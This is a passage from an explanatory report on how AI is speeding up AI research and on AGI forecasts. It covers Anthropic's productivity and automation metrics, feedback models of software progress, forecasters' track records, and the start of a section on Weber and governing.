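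Counting code avoids relying on opinion, but a line of code may not be worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if a line of code is still worth as much, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

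It is unclear how much AI's extra code speeds up research, because the gain depends on coding's share of the job and on whether AI uses more lines than a person would. In a textbook formula, a researcher's output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share. If coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If it is a fifth, the gain is only about 1.5-fold. And if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code is equivalent to less than three times as much human-written code.

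Doubling everyone's working speed would not double a company's progress, because experiments still take time and chips. Even an accurate figure for individual researchers would therefore need converting. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and puts the corresponding figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic's estimate was far higher, at roughly ten times the speed-up it then observed. Under the two lower conversions, METR's estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast would require individual researchers to work roughly three to five times as fast. That is well below the 12 in the polls and above Kwa's minimum of two, so the different kinds of evidence are less contradictory than they look.

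### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much research AI does, as distinct from how fast the research goes. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that every leading company could publish, including an automation index that uses a scale from Epoch AI.

The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

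Anthropic's models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. This is inexpensive and covers far more than human raters could, but a model may overrate other models' work, as the AI judge did with freelance projects. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. The rise since February is probably better evidence than the 26% figure, if the rating method stayed the same.

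The headline figure may also draw attention away from collaborative work, which could matter more for speed. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the company would work only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% in which AI collaborates also took half as long, total time would fall to 42% of the original, making the work 2.4 times as fast. Most of the gain in the second case comes from the collaborative work, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI as an assistant.

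Deciding what to try next is harder to hand over to AI than writing code. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. That is a large improvement for five months, but the test covers only single steps. People still choose the overall research programme, as they do when working with OpenAI's agents.

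### Will each improvement make the next one faster?

Doubling the pace of AI development once would shorten the wait for AGI, but a pace that keeps rising would shorten it much more. Economists describe this difference with a simple feedback model. In the model, software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work, which is like doubling the number of AI researchers at no extra cost. The model uses r for the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort spent on it so far doubles.

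To double software once, total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, because good ideas get harder to find. But after each doubling there are also twice as many AI researchers to supply that effort. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work. The last column below gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes six months.

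| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2 years |

The model assumes that AI does all the research, that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, and that r stays constant over a thousandfold improvement. It also ignores the time that experiments and training runs take. With r at 1.5, the tenth doubling would take about three weeks, less time than developers usually need to train one large model, so the fastest progress the model predicts is unrealistic.

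Nobody knows r for today's AI research. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of effort and results. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit, made a central guess of 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ten doublings would take about 15 months if r were 3.6 and about 9,000 years if it were 0.4.

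Naam gives a much lower estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He calculates that even with fully autonomous AI researchers, the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to r, r would be between about 0.1 and 0.2. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

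METR's doubling does not show which of these people is right. A company's pace jumps when its researchers first get capable assistants, whatever the value of r. The pace would then slow if r were below 1 and nothing else changed. Repeated acceleration on a fixed budget would be much stronger evidence for a high r. There are hints of acceleration, though not on a fixed budget. METR's list of reasons it might have underestimated the speed-up, reprinted in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

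### Money, chips and experiments

Several critics think spending explains more of the speed-up than METR allows. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes two sceptical responses, from his colleague David Holtz and from Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. One complaint was that the study lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions. The other was that spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities, and to be driving them. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also attribute the speed-up to spending.

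METR's finding about training addresses only part of this objection, because developers also buy computing power for experiments and for running agents. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If AI labour sped up the research, Anthropic had to pay for the computing power behind it. The explanations based on AI labour and on spending therefore overlap, and they differ mainly over what happens once spending stops growing. In the feedback model, better software supplies more AI researchers at no extra cost. If spending is the cause, the number of AI researchers grows only as fast as the budget.

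For now the budget is growing very quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year. This is a feedback loop too, because revenue pays for chips, which run agents that help build the models customers pay for. But the loop depends on customers and investors, and no company can grow tenfold a year for long.

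Experiments could limit progress more than money does. Redwood guesses that making researchers five times faster would double the overall pace of progress. That guess fits two very different accounts of how research works. In the first, researchers' own work takes up five-eighths of a project's time, and the rest is spent waiting for experiments that can't be shortened. In the second, faster researchers find ways to reduce the wait, for example by designing smaller experiments, so every fivefold gain in their speed doubles the pace again.

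| Researchers work faster by a factor of | Progress if the waiting time is fixed | Progress if researchers can work round it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 7.3 |

The accounts agree about the present but disagree about what comes next, so measuring today's speed-up cannot easily show which is right. Past data do not help much either. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers could substitute for computing power, but in a version that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, more of one was of little use without more of the other.

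Large numbers of agents may also get in each other's way. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel and finds that adding agents speeds up problem-solving but helps much less with solving harder problems. In the feedback model, suppose that doubling the number of agents gives only 1.4 times as much useful research. With r at 1.5, each doubling of software would then take about 1.12 times as long as the last, instead of 0.79 times, so progress would slow down rather than accelerate. Some estimates of r already allow for this effect, so applying the correction to them would count it twice. Naam warns that the experiments are few and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

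### Is general ability growing faster too?

All of this assumes that a faster rise on Anthropic's index means faster progress towards AGI, which METR itself gives reasons to doubt. The news agency AP explains that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

A low baseline may also inflate the 1.9. METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal rate were a third higher than the one METR measured, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.4. The late arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may be one reason the baseline was low. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. Anthropic released its first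 in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period, so part of the later speed-up may come from a new kind of training that people invented.

METR notes that the index has also erred in the other direction, sometimes rising more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same amount of ability as a point lower down, so "twice as fast" is less exact than it sounds. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence, including today's benchmarks, is not enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading. It may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

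The most useful missing number for estimating the distance to AGI is the rate of improvement on messy work. OpenAI's task records are the closest available measure, and at 80% reliability they implied that task length increased by only about a third over seven months. If AI assistance halved the time horizon's doubling time from 131 days to about 65 on tasks that a computer can check, but didn't change the rate of progress on other work, benchmark scores would pull further ahead of what employers see, and a system with no weak faculty would arrive hardly any sooner. If messy work sped up just as much, a 14-month lag behind the benchmarks would shrink to seven months.

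## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how good has their record been?

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century, although the forecasters had much the same evidence about benchmarks, office work and research automation. They differ partly because they are dating different milestones, but more because they disagree about what will happen once AI can do AI research.

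### What LEAP's 2050 means

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May.

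LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard will not rise if people get better at their jobs.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

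It is tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. The overall chance is

P(AGI by a given year) = 0.8 × P(AGI by that year, if it comes before 2100)

That gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' estimate reaches 50% in about 2057, when the second factor would be 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies the medians of two separate answers and assumes that the second factor rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

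The wording of the question may push the dates later still. LEAP asked when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, and agreement could take years, because a single occupation in which AI lags would justify a "no". Huang, Brockman and Marcus disagreed about the same models in 2026. A footnote to the article describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition requires higher performance but allows more exceptions.

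The survey closed before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Nobody knows how much these would have changed the experts' forecasts, which had changed only a little in the previous nine months. On the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

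On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The two figures are different kinds of average, but they suggest that many panelists think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

### The AI Futures Project's 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. It became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

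On 10 November 2026 the group published new forecasts of when AI will reach two milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the first, a superhuman AI researcher, as reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, a "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

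All the forecasters in the update think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that the expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The main new evidence was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which implies that AI makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the group's computer model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of any member's. The group responded by extending simple trends and adjusting its model.

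Extending the trends gives dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. Research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, would reach that level in July or September 2027 if recent progress continued in a straight line. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.

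An example from August shows how sensitive such lines are. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the date of an easier milestone, the point at which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. If engineers work u times faster with AI, the method assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that u was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that u would be 20 at the milestone. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

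If u in August was 1.2, the top of the range in METR's latest trial with developers, the date moves to May 2029. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, the date moves to November 2027. None of these inputs is unreasonable, but the resulting dates are 18 months apart.

The group's full model adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. The group ran it many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was making that development 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Half of those runs produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. That date moves later if the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

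Keeping only the runs that match what happened is sound if the model is basically right. But a model that gave what happened less than a 4% chance may be wrong in ways that no choice of settings can fix, and the runs that pass the filter are by definition unusual for that model. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but say they could not reach strong conclusions.

Nearly all the methods also depend on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. In August, Kokotajlo was encouraged that three ways of estimating when automated coding would arrive gave nearly the same answer. But the authors had chosen the inputs themselves, and they accept in a note to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

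### Seven years of moving medians

The group has published its past forecasts, which is unusual. The table gives the year by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. By AGI they mean roughly the expert-dominating AI. Most of the figures are from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures are adjusted by the shift of about a year and a half given in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

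| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

*AI 2027* took its date from its forecasters' modal year, the single most likely one for AGI, but even at publication they did not expect AGI that year. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, when the total chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2030. The *AI 2027* forecasters complain that newspapers exaggerated the change in their forecast by comparing their old modal year with their new medians.

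Even so, both medians moved at least two years later during 2025. Marcus celebrated the shift in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and called the scenario a work of fiction. The shift was partly due to a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, an assumption that METR's report undermined eleven months later.

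Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher is now 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes him as saying it was about 2030 before METR's report. He changed it because of that report, which studied one company and relies mostly on evidence the public cannot see.

### Sentinel, Patel, Christiano and the companies

Other forecasters moved in the same direction in November. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade". He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

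Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its present pace. A Japanese article on his interview with Patel, *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), reports that he based this on the recent burst of mathematical results and METR's estimate.

Company leaders have been predicting early dates for longer. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors noted in their scenario. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" but gave no year (quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

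| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that an AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Survey | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Survey | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
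| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | Trends, a model and judgement | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026, in Croxton | Superhuman AI | Forecasters' judgement | About 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | Argument from AI doing AI research | By 2030 |
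| Christiano, November 2026 | AI far beyond human ability | Judgement | About one in three within a year |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI as each defines it | Judgement | Within five years |

Even people who worry about AI do not all accept November's dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and fears that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. Most of the AI safety community still thinks in terms of a few years, not a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

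### Why do the dates differ by 30 years?

Differing definitions of AGI explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is in most respects harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, so it should come later. Yet the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will meet the expert standard before 2028, while LEAP's answers imply only about a 20% chance that it will meet the professional standard by 2039.

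Some details of the definitions do favour an earlier date for the AI Futures Project. Its milestones can be met by a system that exists only inside a company, while LEAP's system must be on sale and affordable. The project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. LEAP's article includes no such condition, so a panelist who expected governments to slow AI down would presumably have given a later date. These differences could explain a gap of a few years, but hardly one of 20 or 30.

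The research feedback loop matters much more. Patel says he changed his mind because he came to believe that automating AI research would squeeze a great deal of progress into a single year. A forecaster who accepts this only has to estimate when AI research will be automated and can expect everything else soon afterwards, while one who rejects it has to estimate how long AI will take to learn law, medicine, management and every other desk job at roughly the present rate.

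Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, is a well-known critic of the loop. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI was still decades away. They thought progress depended on far more computing power and on changes across the whole economy, which automated researchers could not supply alone.

His firm and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what test scores mean. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect high scores and still give a late date, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize.

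More benchmark results can't easily settle that disagreement, since both sides can expect them. Records of ordinary work would be better evidence. Naam uses such records from OpenAI and Google to dispute the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which he argues imply AI agents able to do years of human work by next year. His figures at least concern the kind of work that LEAP's definition requires.

Assumptions about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, account for some of the rest. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than one year, 50% less than four and 75% less than ten. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread through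 the economy, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably exist before most employers have finished adopting human-level AI.

If he is right, anyone who won't call AI AGI until it does most office jobs will date AGI after superintelligence. LEAP asks about ability, not adoption, but its panelists can agree that AGI has arrived only if they have evidence for every occupation. In licensed professions such as law and medicine, that evidence may not exist until regulators let AI do the work. A panelist who expects regulators to be slow could therefore reasonably give a late date for AGI, even if they expect the technology to come early.

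### The old forecasts were too early

AI has a long history of confident predictions that failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these and many others.

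The list is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it can't be used to measure how often AI forecasters are wrong, because it includes only predictions that failed or are still open. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records successes. By September it had marked one of five settled forecasts as correct. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce that year.

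By design, the ledger covers the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Its verdicts also don't reflect how far off a forecast's timing was. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and the ledger marks this as missed. Anthropic has since said that Claude writes 80% of its code, so his forecast was too early for his own company and wrong for the world.

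### The recent forecasts were mostly too late

Over the past two years, forecasters of measurable AI results have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that level in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points.

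Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts had thought the outcome nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 cases, but the table shows that this one was part of a pattern.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 | Too late |
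| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 | Too late |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) | 94% by September 2026 | Too late |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too late |
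| Revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion | Too late |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the end of 2025 | 88% (survey for 2025) | 81% | Too early |
| Overall pace of progress in 2025 | 100% of the pace in *AI 2027* | About 65% | Too early |

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the LEAP panel, published the widest comparison of forecasters' records in October. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they predicted something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

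Todd also scored his own five formal forecasts. Three came out within the range he had given, and the other two predicted far slower progress than occurred. He had given a 7% chance to AI solving a famous open mathematical problem by the end of 2027, and AI did it in 2026. He thinks he made two mistakes. In early 2025 he placed his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and the faster one continued. He also overlooked that, early in a test's life, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

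His comparison has two weaknesses. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite likely, so he is not a neutral judge of whether people were too sceptical. The measures are also mostly benchmarks and company revenue. Results for both are easy to find, and developers can train models to score well on benchmarks. On the wider economy, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

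His rule for company leaders is also hard to extend to AGI. The rule would turn their prediction of AGI within five years of early 2025 into a date between 2030 and 2040. But it is based on claims about the next few months, and it may not work for claims about the next few years, which depend much more on whether today's trends last.

### How LEAP and *AI 2027* did on their own questions

In the spring, LEAP asked its panelists how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, AI had made most of the progress that panelists expected by December. Todd, who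 had predicted 6 hours, thought in October that his forecast was on track.

The same survey asked when the figure would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. Counting to the end of each forecast year, the experts' answer implies one doubling every 23 months and the superforecasters' one every 13 months. METR's measured average since 2019 is about six and a half months, so the experts' answer implies that the trend would slow almost at once to less than a third of its historical rate. Few trends continue for ever, but the panel seems to have expected a slowdown by default, and within days the Mythos result was evidence against one.

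This probably means LEAP's AGI dates are also too late, though it is unclear by how much. A panelist who underestimated time horizons could still be right about how long AI will take to handle every desk job.

The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the opposite direction at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

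The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but they thought that was a worse measure. They graded their own scenario but published every prediction and its result, so others can check the grading. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

Although progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario was closer to events than most forecasts, and no one else had described much of what happened in such detail. A wrong pace also matters less for planning than a wrong direction. If research continued at the same 65% pace, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029, whereas the scenario placed both in 2027.

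In August, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. By November, they judged that a speed-up of 1.7 from AI put reality five months ahead on that measure. The reversal probably reflects how little anyone outside the companies knew about AI's contribution in August, more than any change in the research itself.

### How much should one report change a forecast?

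A forecaster who uses evidence well should not know in advance which way the next revision will go, since any change that can be foreseen belongs in today's forecast. In symbols,

P(today) = the expected value of P(next year)

A long run of revisions in one direction is a sign that the forecaster was reacting too slowly. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. In hindsight, he could have moved it much further in 2021. By November 2025 he had pushed it back four years, to 2035, and during 2026 he has moved it earlier again. Revisions in both directions seem a better sign, but they make his latest date hard to rely on for long.

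Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also revised his forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), he roughly halved his estimate of the chance that AI would automate AI research within three years. He assumed that time horizons would double every 170 days, so AI would take four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. Then several models in a row beat his expectations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the 2025 doubling time at about three and a half months, at 50% reliability. At that rate, the same number of doublings would take two and a half years. Even after this revision, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, well below the figure implied by METR's assessment.

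Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their dates sharply in November were correcting an earlier failure. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and he asks what anyone expected METR to find. His criticism is partly fair, but the companies had an interest in making that claim and METR did not. Forecasters could therefore reasonably change their dates in response to METR's estimate, even though the companies' statements should not have persuaded them to.

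It is more doubtful whether this should move a forecast by three years. At the low end of METR's range, AI would make Anthropic's progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected that speedup, and the AI Futures Project's model could have accommodated it with little change.

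## What does governing require, and how much of it has AI taken on?

These forecasts are all about when machines will gain certain abilities. An AI that beat every expert at every desk job could probably write better budgets and clearer tax rules than any ministry, but nobody would have to obey them. Governing also requires other people's obedience, which does not automatically grow as AI improves.

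The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known account of why people obey. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. The police may use force, and security guards may use some with the state's permission, but a landlord who drags out a tenant breaks the law. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber defined rule as the probability that a given group will obey a command. People may think a command rightful because it follows tradition, because they are devoted to an exceptional leader, or because it comes from someone appointed under valid rules. Modern states rely mostly on valid rules.

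### Six functions of government

Governing can be broken into six functions, and greater intelligence would help with each of them without being enough for any.

| Function | What more intelligence could add | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Forecasts of what each choice would cost and who would gain | A reason why the choice should bind people who disagree |
| Making binding rules | Faster and more consistent drafting | Enactment by a body that courts and officials recognise |
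| Deciding individual cases | Quicker and often more accurate decisions | Reliable facts, the legal power to decide, and someone to hear appeals |
| Enforcing | Better detection and planning | Police and prisons, or control over payments and accounts |
| Raising revenue | Finding unpaid tax | Employers and banks that report income and hand over money |
| Being accepted as entitled to rule | Good results and persuasive explanations | People's belief that the ruler has the right |

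Setting goals is partly a problem of knowledge, because voters often want things that cannot be had together, but some disagreements would remain even with perfect knowledge. Suppose one voter ranks hospitals first, then schools, then roads. A second ranks schools first, then roads, then hospitals, and a third ranks roads first, then hospitals, then schools. Two of the three prefer hospitals to schools, two prefer schools to roads, and two prefer roads to hospitals. Whichever option a government picks, a majority would prefer another, so even a more capable planner could not find a majority favourite. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings always meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result.

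Deciding individual cases is much easier to hand over. Weber compared the modern judge to a slot machine that takes in the facts and a fee and gives back a judgment with reasons. Much routine administration works that way and often requires only basic arithmetic. The difficulty is usually with the facts, which may be missing, out of date or in dispute.

A modern state enforces many of its decisions by stopping a payment, freezing an account or withholding a tax refund. Software with access to the right databases can do all of these, so it needs permission more than physical force. Tax collection also depends on cooperation, because most income tax arrives through employers who deduct it before paying their staff. If employers stopped cooperating, better software would recover little of it.

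Weber also saw that formal authority can hide who holds power. He wrote that a political master faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts. A minister who cannot judge the advice she receives may simply approve it. Greater intelligence would not give an AI the right to rule, but it could leave every minister dependent on the AI's advice in this way, without any change in the law.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

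Governments handed over large numbers of individual decisions before generative AI existed, and two of the worst failures are well documented.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. The software divided that total evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

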